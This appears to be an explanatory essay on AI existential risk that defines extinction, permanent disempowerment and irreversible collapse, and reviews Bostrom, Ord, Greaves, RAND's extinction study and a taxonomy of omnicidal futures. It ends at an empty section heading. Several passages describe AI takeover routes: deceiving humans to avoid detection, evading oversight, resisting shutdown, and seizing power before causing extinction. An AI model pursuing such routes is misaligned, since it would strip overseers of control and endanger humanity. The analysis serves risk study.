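# Extinction, Permanent Disempowerment and Permanent Loss of Societal Infrastructure from AI as Tail Risks

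## The three outcomes and what makes a loss permanent

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are trying to build what researchers call superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people in almost every field. Some of the people doing this work believe it could end in a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Discussion of the worst case centres on three outcomes. Human extinction means that no humans remain. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it. Permanent loss of societal infrastructure, or irreversible collapse, means that humans survive but can never restore the technical and institutional systems that a civilisation needs.

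All three outcomes are existential catastrophes, events that end humanity or permanently destroy most of what its future could have been. The term is narrower than global catastrophe, which covers very large worldwide harm whether or not recovery is possible. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt their countries within a century.

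According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad routes to these outcomes: people turning very capable AI into a weapon, or people losing control of it. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It does not by itself amount to any of the three outcomes, because operators might regain control after a ruinous year with nearly everyone still alive.

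Some people think the chance of AI causing extinction, permanent disempowerment or permanent loss of societal infrastructure is negligible. Others treat such an outcome as a tail event, one at the extreme end of the range a forecaster considers possible, and still others expect it. Readers can compare these positions only if they know which outcome each one is about.

### What a claim about risk contains

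In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers posted warnings about AI on the same evening. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on how people can supervise increasingly capable AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three posts together, but they make different claims.

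A full claim about this kind of risk includes an outcome, how many people it affects, whether it is permanent, a probability and a time horizon. Hubinger's claim has all five, because extinction is permanent. Coxon's has no probability, because "could" fits one chance in a thousand as well as one in two. Marks also gives no probability, and specifies only one end of the range of outcomes.

Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher who was then joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and added that "most people could die", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported. An irreversible loss of control is permanent whatever the death toll, but a catastrophe that killed most people might not be, because the survivors might rebuild.

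A probability is also misleading when its outcome isn't fixed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton gave a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things can go very badly without human extinction, so Amodei's figure is compatible with any extinction estimate from zero to 25%. Both numbers circulate as p(doom), an informal term for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. As Axios noted, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control. Small changes in wording also matter. Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical answer was 5% for extinction or similarly severe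 outcomes, and 10% when they were asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

The time horizon matters as much as any of the others. A 10% chance per decade, if it held steady, would come to about 65% over a century, while a 10% chance spread over the whole century is about 1% per decade.

### From Bostrom to Ord

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He measured a danger by its scope (how many people are at risk), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Leaving probability aside, he sorted risks into six categories by whether their scope is personal, local or global and whether their intensity is "endurable" or "terminal". Personal risks include a stolen car (endurable) and a fatal crash (terminal), and local risks include a recession (endurable) and a genocide (terminal).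 The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

Bostrom used "terminal" for outcomes that leave their targets "either annihilated or irreversibly crippled" in their potential to live the life they aspire to. For a single person, he counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal. The idea that people could survive and still lose nearly everything was therefore present from the start. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

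In 2013 Bostrom reworded this, defining an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The word "premature" is there because every species ends eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. The word "desirable" means the definition also covers a civilisation that keeps developing, but in a direction nobody should want.

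Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gave a wide readership a shorter definition. An existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The two terms are easy to confuse. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, from Convergence Analysis, cites a pandemic model described as giving a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This presumably meant the chance of a catastrophe, since any global pandemic surely carries some existential risk. Ord sorts catastrophes by the kind of world humanity is locked into: one without humans, one without civilisation, or one whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

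Bostrom and Ord both exclude temporary disasters from existential risk, however terrible they are. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, a decade-long Nazi-style Reich and a passing dark age as endurable risks, and Ord likewise excludes new dark ages. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar needlessly high and demotes mass suffering on a planetary scale to a lesser class of risk. Bostrom did write that an endurable risk need not be acceptable or minor, but he also called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, which gives the objection some support. Still, "existential" is defined by how long a loss lasts and how much of the future it takes, not by how much suffering it causes.

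A harder objection concerns the word "potential". Bostrom counted as a catastrophe any future in which human life continues but humankind never develops into "posthumanity", a stage far beyond present abilities. Ord holds that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then locking in the present state would also qualify. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but still ruins the child's future. Many people would find a permanent, peaceful version of today's world disappointing at worst. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that definitions of this kind rest on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share (roughly, that value adds up across people, that humans should transcend their biology and that the far future matters enormously). They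 have a point about the broadest cases, but their objection has less force against the three outcomes discussed here, which people with ordinary values would also call disasters.

### Survival, capacity and agency

A more recent classification, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), names those outcomes directly. It describes the state of the world by whether humans are alive, whether they can maintain or restore a viable civilisation, and whether they have meaningful agency, defined as the practical ability to set large goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. Each dimension has its own endpoint. Human extinction means that all living members of *Homo sapiens* have disappeared. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that the capacity for a viable civilised future is permanently lost, even if people remain. Permanent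 human disempowerment means that humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic mechanism for restoring it.

| Outcome | Humans alive | Capacity for civilisation | Influence over the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | None in human hands | None |
| Irreversible collapse | Yes | Gone for good | Survivors may run their own affairs, with little reach |
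| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, possibly billions | May be intact or growing | Gone for good |
| Recoverable catastrophe | Yes | Damaged but restorable | Kept, or possible to regain |

Disempowerment is the clearest case of the dimensions separating. People could be numerous, healthy and rich, with every power station running, and still have no say in humanity's future. In a collapse, the power stations are dead and nobody can rebuild them, but no outside force need rule the survivors. Extinction is less independent because it also ends human capacity and human agency. It could still happen without a prior collapse, however, and a collapse need not lead to extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Showing that AI could wreck the world's institutions is therefore not enough to show that it could cause extinction, which would take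 some further mechanism that reaches everyone who is left.

The outcomes overlap in some cases. A few million farmers without metallurgy may govern their own villages freely but have very little influence over the long-term future, so a sufficiently deep collapse also looks like disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the endpoints can coincide, and that a collapse could be materially recoverable while humans remain permanently disempowered, which might happen if AI systems did the rebuilding and stayed in control of what they rebuilt.

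The number of deaths is a poor indicator of whether a loss is permanent. Survivors of a catastrophe that killed most of humanity might be able to rebuild, while permanent disempowerment might involve no deaths.

### How long is permanent?

A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish duration from recoverability and conclude that failure to rebuild by some date doesn't prove the loss is permanent. Anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why restoration stays out of reach. Two disasters with similar immediate losses can differ completely in recoverability if one spares knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction and the other permanently removes them.

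An outcome is what actually happens, while a probability expresses someone's uncertainty about what will happen. If the survivors of a collapse have a one in fifty chance of rebuilding and they rebuild, the collapse was not irreversible, even if the pessimistic forecast was reasonable. A low estimated chance of recovery is evidence that a loss is permanent, but people often report it as though it meant the loss was permanent.

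This standard has awkward results in both directions if it is applied strictly. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove. Only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else goes on rationally hoping for liberation, perhaps until the last human dies. The loss is permanent from the first day, but no ordinary person can ever know it. On the other hand, almost nothing is strictly impossible. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. If a loss were permanent only when recovery was impossible in this sense, no loss would be permanent.

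The natural fix is to count only realistic possibilities of recovery. Greaves points out that the difference between a realistic possibility and a bare one has to be a matter of probability. She gives the example of a global dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", a chance of around 1% that somebody eventually overthrows it, and argues that the takeover would still be an existential catastrophe. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord also counts collapses with "some remote chance of recovery" as existential catastrophes, and says that he leaves the thresholds vague on purpose. Even Sienicki and Sienicki's strict definition of disempowerment refers to the loss of "realistic" ways back, and "realistic" presumably means more than negligibly likely.

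People deciding in advance what to prevent can only use the looser sense, because they can't know whether a loss would ever be reversed. The strict distinction still matters when describing a loss that has already happened. In either case, "no realistic way back" implies a probability, and a claim that uses the phrase is clearer if it states that probability as a number.

Ord dates a slow catastrophe to its point of no return, so his estimates for the next hundred years include harms that become unavoidable in that period but arrive after it. By this definition, a catastrophe from AI could happen this decade even if everyone alive today survived the decade.

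### Putting the probabilities together

Since the three endpoints can follow a visible disaster or arrive without one, an estimate of existential risk has two branches. Sienicki and Sienicki write the sum in a form equivalent to this:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe)

"Catastrophe" means a specified civilisation-scale disaster in which AI plays a part. Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints given that the disaster has happened. The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual handover of decisions to machines that becomes irreversible even though no single day looks like a disaster.

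Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, Q is 0.9, and the chance of reaching an endpoint without any catastrophe is 2%. The chance of reaching an endpoint through a catastrophe is then 0.05 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.5%. Adding the 2% gives a total chance of 2.5%.

In this example, four fifths of the risk comes from the branch without a catastrophe. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would report 0.5%, a fifth of the correct total, while one who treated every catastrophe as existential and ignored the other branch would report 5%, twice the correct total. Halving the chance of a catastrophe lowers the total from 2.5% to 2.25%, as does raising Q from 0.9 to 0.95, for instance through better stores of food and knowledge. Halving the risk from the branch without a catastrophe lowers the total to 1.5%. Other numbers could reverse these priorities, and Sienicki and Sienicki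 offer none of their own. The equation follows from the rules of probability and doesn't show what causes any of the outcomes.

Q is the chance of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment together, so the chance that some humans survive overstates it. Multiplying the three separate chances can also give the wrong answer, because it assumes the failures are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a catastrophe humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction, 96% of avoiding irreversible collapse and 93% of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives about 88.4%. If no two of the failures ever occur together, Q is 88%. If the rarer failures occur only in worlds where the more common ones also occur, Q is 93%. Some overlap is certain, because extinction is also a permanent loss of human agency.

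### Peace, 99% and 100%

The case for giving permanence so much weight owes a great deal to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater.

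Parfit thinks killing the last 1% of people would be worse than killing the first 99%, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. With eight billion people alive, the first step would kill 7.92 billion and the second 80 million, so he would plainly be wrong if only the deaths counted. But civilisation is a few thousand years old, and Earth, as Ord notes, will remain habitable for hundreds of millions more. All later generations would have to descend from the 80 million survivors.

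But the comparison assumes that the survivors recover. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari retells it with a remnant left in a dark age "that could last centuries". If that dark age never ended, the second step would be much smaller, because the 99% war would already have taken much of what the 100% war would take. Parfit's argument depends on the loss of the future, and extinction is the surest way to lose it.

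Greaves turns this thought into a definition. She begins with extinction itself and finds it too narrow, since it leaves out a war after which survivors live at subsistence level forever, and also an oppressive world government that never falls. So she uses extinction as a benchmark. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "expected" means averaged over the possible futures according to their probability. In symbols, an event C qualifies when

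E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

V is the value of the future, and X is humanity going extinct immediately and painlessly. The bracket on the right is therefore all the value that could be lost. α is the large fraction, which Greaves suggests could be set at 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

Her example of a dictatorship with a small chance of being overthrown shows why the choice of α matters. Two people who chose different values could disagree about whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe even if they agreed on every fact about the regime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover and 0 after immediate extinction, that life under the regime is worth 5, and that an overthrow restores the full 100. With a 1% chance of overthrow, the expected value after the takeover is about 6, a loss of 94, so the takeover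 counts at a threshold of either 50% or 90%. With a 20% chance, the loss is 76, which counts only at 50%. The takeover stops counting at the 90% threshold once the chance of overthrow passes about 5%, and at the 50% threshold once it passes about 47%.

Greaves adds two refinements. First, the definition should measure what an event would cause rather than what it reveals. When the subjects of the secret dictatorship learn the truth, their expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Second, a loss of value can be enormous without being permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, after which everything returns to normal. The total value lost could match that of extinction, so a definition meant to exclude such a case has to require permanence separately, as Bostrom's did.

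Under the same approach, Greaves argues, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* "need not be a catastrophe" from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent, sentient and flourishing. Few people would call it a disaster if humans evolved into a different species, and she extends the point to replacement by other beings, including artificial ones. She allows that even AI without feelings could in theory lead to a good future if it created large numbers of other beings who lived well. Ord, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, also says that his focus on humanity does not exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. But one of his examples of a catastrophe that people might willingly bring on themselves is replacing humanity with machines incapable of feeling, in the belief that nothing of value would be lost.

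So human extinction and existential catastrophe are different things, and one might occur without the other. If AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds, humanity would be extinct, but on Greaves's definition this would perhaps not be an existential catastrophe. The killing of eight billion people would still be a global catastrophe by anyone's standard. Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly assume that, in the hazardous scenarios they study, biological extinction also ends the prospects that matter. An analyst who thinks successors could carry on those prospects must, in their view, say what would count as continuity. That seems the sensible default, because we don't know whether a given AI system has experiences, and it would be reckless to let AI replace humanity on a guess that it does.

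Greaves acknowledges that her benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Several ethical views deny or doubt this. On some of these views, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never come to exist are not harmed. On others, preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Somebody who holds such a view could still fear a permanent tyranny, but would need a different benchmark for it.

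### Is anything "similarly bad" to extinction?

These disagreements bear on the phrase that Marks used in September 2026. Two days later Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcomes could be similarly bad to human extinction, and what such a sentence was about. Benthall, who develops software for modelling large multi-agent systems, uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of hazard (the probability of the harmful event), exposure (the value of what it threatens) and vulnerability (how easily the event damages what is exposed). For extinction, the exposure is at most every human life from the date of extinction until the sun burns out. Hinton had just told the BBC that anyone who wanted to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Chickens are numerous but have no say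 in what happens to them. Benthall replied that Hinton was describing a fear of domination, which is "a different Exposure".

This criticism is right about the wording. Marks's post neither lists the similar outcomes nor gives a standard of similarity, so a reader cannot tell whether a prosperous world under AI rule counts as one. But the criticism is wrong to suggest that the phrase could not have a clear meaning. Under Greaves's inequality, an outcome is similarly bad if it destroys at least the fraction α of what immediate extinction would destroy. Irreversible collapse and permanent tyranny can both meet that test.

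The meaning it supplies depends on accepting her account of why extinction is bad. Someone who cares about the lost future may rank permanent disempowerment with extinction even if nobody dies. But if extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, a loss of influence that kills nobody is far less bad, and the phrase covers little beyond the death of nearly everyone. People with these two views could sign the same statement, or answer the same survey question about "extinction or similarly severe outcomes", with different events in mind. Naming each outcome and giving it a separate probability avoids the confusion.

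Each outcome also calls for its own evidence, and Benthall's formula helps here. He argues that if the feared route to extinction is an engineered virus, epidemiologists can supply much of the answer, and the remedy includes public health institutions that would be worth having anyway. The question of whether AI could dominate a living humanity calls for evidence about how people have dominated one another in the past, who would pay to keep such systems running, and how easily humans could sabotage their supplies of energy and components.

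## Human extinction: what counts and what it would take

Humanity is extinct only when no human is alive anywhere, including in bunkers, on remote islands and in orbit. Successors to humanity don't count as survivors.

Mass death, even on an unprecedented scale, is different from extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive.

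A near-extinction kills almost everyone but leaves a remnant that might recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks in the 1990s, wanted to wipe out all of humanity except its own several thousand members. That would have been a near-extinction, because the cult's members would have survived.

A population can also lose the ability to reproduce while some of its members are still alive. When the last male northern white rhino died in 2018, two females remained, and neither could bear a calf. Even then, according to The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth*, there was some hope of implanting frozen embryos in southern white rhinos.

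Under ÓhÉigeartaigh's test, an extinction-level catastrophe must kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it must also fall short. The test applies to the cause of extinction, which can come decades before extinction itself. If everyone became infertile tomorrow, the last human would probably die about a century from now. Ord, who dates a catastrophe to its point of no return, would date this one to tomorrow, but under the strict definition humans would not be extinct by 2100. Some forecasting tournaments avoid such puzzles by setting a population cut-off.

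### Why the last survivors matter

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, the population of a large city. Each additional nine in the death rate cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten, so 99.999% leaves 80,000 and 99.9999% leaves 8,000. The death rate would have to reach about 99.99999999% for the expected number of survivors to fall below one.

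Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, asked how likely the survivors of a civilisational collapse would be to die out within about a generation. She worked through three cases and then estimated the point at which extinction becomes more likely than survival.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage in the case | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
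| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | None | Below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | None | Above 50% |

Rodriguez also considers some evidence against this. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 explorers were trained and well supplied, but they became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they didn't know how to hunt there, though the Inuit had lived in the area for millennia. Most city dwellers would be no better prepared. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already have much of the knowledge they would need, and that leftover food would give other survivors time to learn.

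Her optimism also rests on survivors being scattered. If n groups each have an independent probability p of dying out, the chance that they all do is pⁿ. If the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000 with the same odds, it is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups of that size. At 90%, the highest figure she would accept, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

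The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A drought in one region doesn't affect groups elsewhere, but a nuclear winter would hurt all of them at once, and an enemy that hunted for survivors would make the groups' chances of survival almost completely correlated. The calculation suits disasters that end on their own. Rodriguez also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe, which scattered survivors would be much less able to withstand than today's population.

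### How few people could recover?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a reasonable chance of lasting. *Minimum Viable Population*, a set of University of Maryland teaching slides, notes that "reasonable" often means a 95% chance of surviving for 100 years. Estimates for humans range from about a hundred people to several thousand, partly because researchers have answered different questions.

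One approach uses conservation biology's 50/500 rule, under which a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid the harmful effects of inbreeding and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt to later changes. Effective size counts only individuals who can breed with one another without inbreeding or losing diversity, on average one in every five to ten. The Conversation therefore puts the human figures at 250 to 500 people for the short term and 2,500 to 5,000 for the long term. Specialists still argue about the rule. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, cites a proposal to double both numbers, which by the same conversion would raise the long-term human figure to between 5,000 and 10,000.

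Other studies estimate directly how many people a group needs to survive. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations by Marin and Beluffi in which a group could reasonably survive if it started with more than 98 people. The simulations covered heredity and social life, but not whether so few people would have the skills and labour to keep themselves alive. *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident* (Bird, Condie and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the first settlers of Sahul, the Ice Age landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea, needed to number at least about 1,300 to avoid dying out.

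Falling below the minimum doesn't make extinction certain, although some researchers treat it that way. *Living on the edge*, a simulation of the Neanderthals' disappearance, counted any population below 5,000 as extinct on the grounds that it had passed a point of no return. Rodriguez gives the counterexample of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Those 350 had working farms and millions of neighbours, so they are better evidence that a small group can have enough genetic diversity to recover than that it can survive alone. Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest* describes a genetic study which estimated that the ancestors of modern humans dwindled to about 1,280 breeding individuals. This is a closer parallel because, if the study is right, they recovered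 without farms or neighbours.

A small group can also die out through bad luck with births. Demographers usually take 2.1 children per woman as enough to keep a population steady. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) put the threshold for avoiding extinction at about 2.7 in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*. They modelled family lines that each start with one woman, letting the number and sex of the children vary by chance. Chance averages out in a country of millions, but a tiny group can die out because one generation happens to be all boys. Even so, six of the 100 populations that Cuaresma and colleagues simulated at 2.1 children per woman survived and kept growing. The model leaves out migration, which would let a struggling group find partners elsewhere.

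A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors, far more than any of these figures. It would probably not cause extinction unless something else kept killing the survivors or prevented them from feeding themselves.

### The RAND study

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

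The team counted only the death of the entire species as extinction, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify. They asked whether AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. Vermeer doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers, and this approach did not require one. The team then examined what AI might do with three hazards commonly regarded as existential.

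RAND researchers concluded that even if AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries hold, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. Their report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the constraints and cause extinction by this route.

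Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat, but in the report the team concluded only that it could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The difficulty is again in killing the last survivors. Some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to reach them after most of the people who kept its own infrastructure running had died.

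The third hazard was climate change. Vermeer writes that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people would move, to the poles if they had to. But deliberate geoengineering with much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the team's hypothesis. The Sociable reports that the team also found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

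Across the three hazards, the team judged that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive humans, so that they help it and don't detect what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of these would fail, according to Vermeer, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Axios reported in September 2026 that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios also pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously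 and maliciously. Models are also improving month by month, so a judgement about current systems soon goes out of date.

The study is less reassuring than its starting hypothesis might suggest. The hypothesis was that no scenario is conclusive, so a merely possible scenario wouldn't refute it, and it could hold even if the danger were considerable. The team found that one hazard looked insufficient to cause extinction, that a second couldn't be ruled out, and that a third could cause extinction, though AI's role in it was unclear. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, but he opposes halting its development on that account.

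### What if AI takes control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, responded a month later with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three hazards, and that choosing those three meant trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than RAND's researchers.

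Its larger objection is that an AI could take power first and cause extinction afterward. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory in order to rule it. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly one in every 8,000 people in the country. An AI might similarly show enough strength that people gave up. It might also manipulate what they believe, or steal money and hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

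RAND imagined an AI attacking people who could still fight back, whereas in the Observatory's account they have already lost. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons still holds in that case, because it concerns what the weapons would do to a dispersed population, whoever fired them. Its finding about isolated communities holds only for a single attack, since an AI that ruled the world could return for them decades later. Deception would matter while the AI was gaining power and much less afterwards, when nobody could intervene.

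RAND's most convincing requirement is that AI be able to run without human maintainers. An AI that depended on human engineers and power workers could not kill them all until machines could do their jobs, however long it had ruled. It would also need a reason to keep killing people until nobody was left. The Observatory concedes this when it writes that extinction would follow "if desired". Without such a reason, an AI that took over might leave humans alive but permanently disempowered. So RAND's general conclusion, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, holds reasonably well for a direct attack but not for the period after a takeover.

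The reply doesn't explain how an AI would become a power that people can't beat. The German army was already in the Netherlands and winning when it bombed Rotterdam, so the episode shows only how few deaths it can take to make people surrender to such a power. One commenter complained that the post offered no concrete strategy and had shifted the argument from extinction to loss of control. The complaint is fair, but a study of extinction ought to consider takeover if it really is easier than killing everyone directly.

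The two sides also agree on more than the exchange suggests. The Observatory praises RAND for focusing on AI's capabilities, and notes that RAND's full report treats two of its three routes from AI to nuclear use as serious risks, though RAND doesn't expect them to cause extinction.

### Extinction without an intent to kill

RAND's list of requirements begins with an objective, and Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident". Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans, and they classify every such event by who, if anyone, intended to kill. An event that fits several categories goes into the first of them. They illustrate each category with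 a story, presented as a possibility to avoid.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | How many die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and farmland goes to their uses | Most of the people still left by then |
| States | Automated defence policies escalate into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases pathogens | Most people |
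| Individuals | Groups who want humanity dead plan an attack with the help of AI | Most or all people |
| AI | AI systems win power, build an economy that needs no humans, then use the survivors as raw material | Everyone |

"Omnicide" covers near-extinction as well as strict extinction, but only when it results from killing. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates, which would act more slowly, and apologise in case this is a mistake.

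In four of the five categories, no AI needs to intend anyone's death. The contrast with RAND is even sharper because the two works use different standards of intent. Critch and Tsimerman apply the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who commits one murder and causes many other deaths in the process is guilty of mass murder. They therefore classify a war as intentional omnicide even if each government wanted only to defeat its enemy. In the passages The Sociable quotes, RAND means an intention to cause extinction itself. By that standard, extinction is unintended in the first three stories. The robotics company, for instance, vaccinates its own staff and hopes to use the pathogens as a bargaining chip.

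These three stories don't refute RAND's claim, because none of them clearly ends in extinction. The war kills almost everyone and the pathogens kill most people, but even a 99% death toll would leave 80 million survivors. RAND claimed that, with the hazards it studied, killing the survivors too would take an actor who was trying to do it. It never denied that AI could contribute to disasters on this scale by accident.

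The machine economy is a harder case for RAND because most of the deaths in it are unintended. In that story, robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers, and humans lose first their economic importance and then their political power. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. Machines deliberately kill some violent protesters, but most of the remaining people die of hunger or other side effects.

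Unlike a war or a pandemic, this process doesn't weaken as people die. In RAND's analysis, an AI had to have extinction as its objective because something had to pursue the last survivors. An economy that kept expanding into every habitable place could have the same effect without that objective. Humans have driven other species extinct in much the same way, by clearing their habitat for farms and cities. According to the RAND report, geoengineering on the necessary scale would have to be hidden from human observers, but the machine economy can expand in full view because people no longer have the power to stop it.

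ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar danger from a single system. A highly capable AI whose goals didn't fully match human ones might treat human oversight as an obstacle and alter the environment on a huge scale, causing extinction through indifference. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, doubts that such an AI would cause extinction. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* (2026), he argues that intelligence is not the same as power. He says that the AI in the thought experiment that turns all available matter into paperclips would need planning permission for its factories, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers.

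That is a good objection as long as courts and planning offices still answer to people, but in the machine economy they no longer do. Extinction by indifference therefore seems plausible mainly if humans have already lost their influence, and anyone who predicts it has to explain how they would lose it.

Walsh thinks the most likely route to extinction is through other humans. In this scenario, AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation, fractures politics and replaces human relationships until society can no longer support human life "at any scale". This route doesn't require intent from the AI either, but the last step is doubtful. Rodriguez expects that tens of millions of people could survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering, even if a catastrophe killed half of humanity and industrial food, water and power then failed everywhere.

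## Permanent disempowerment: survival without influence

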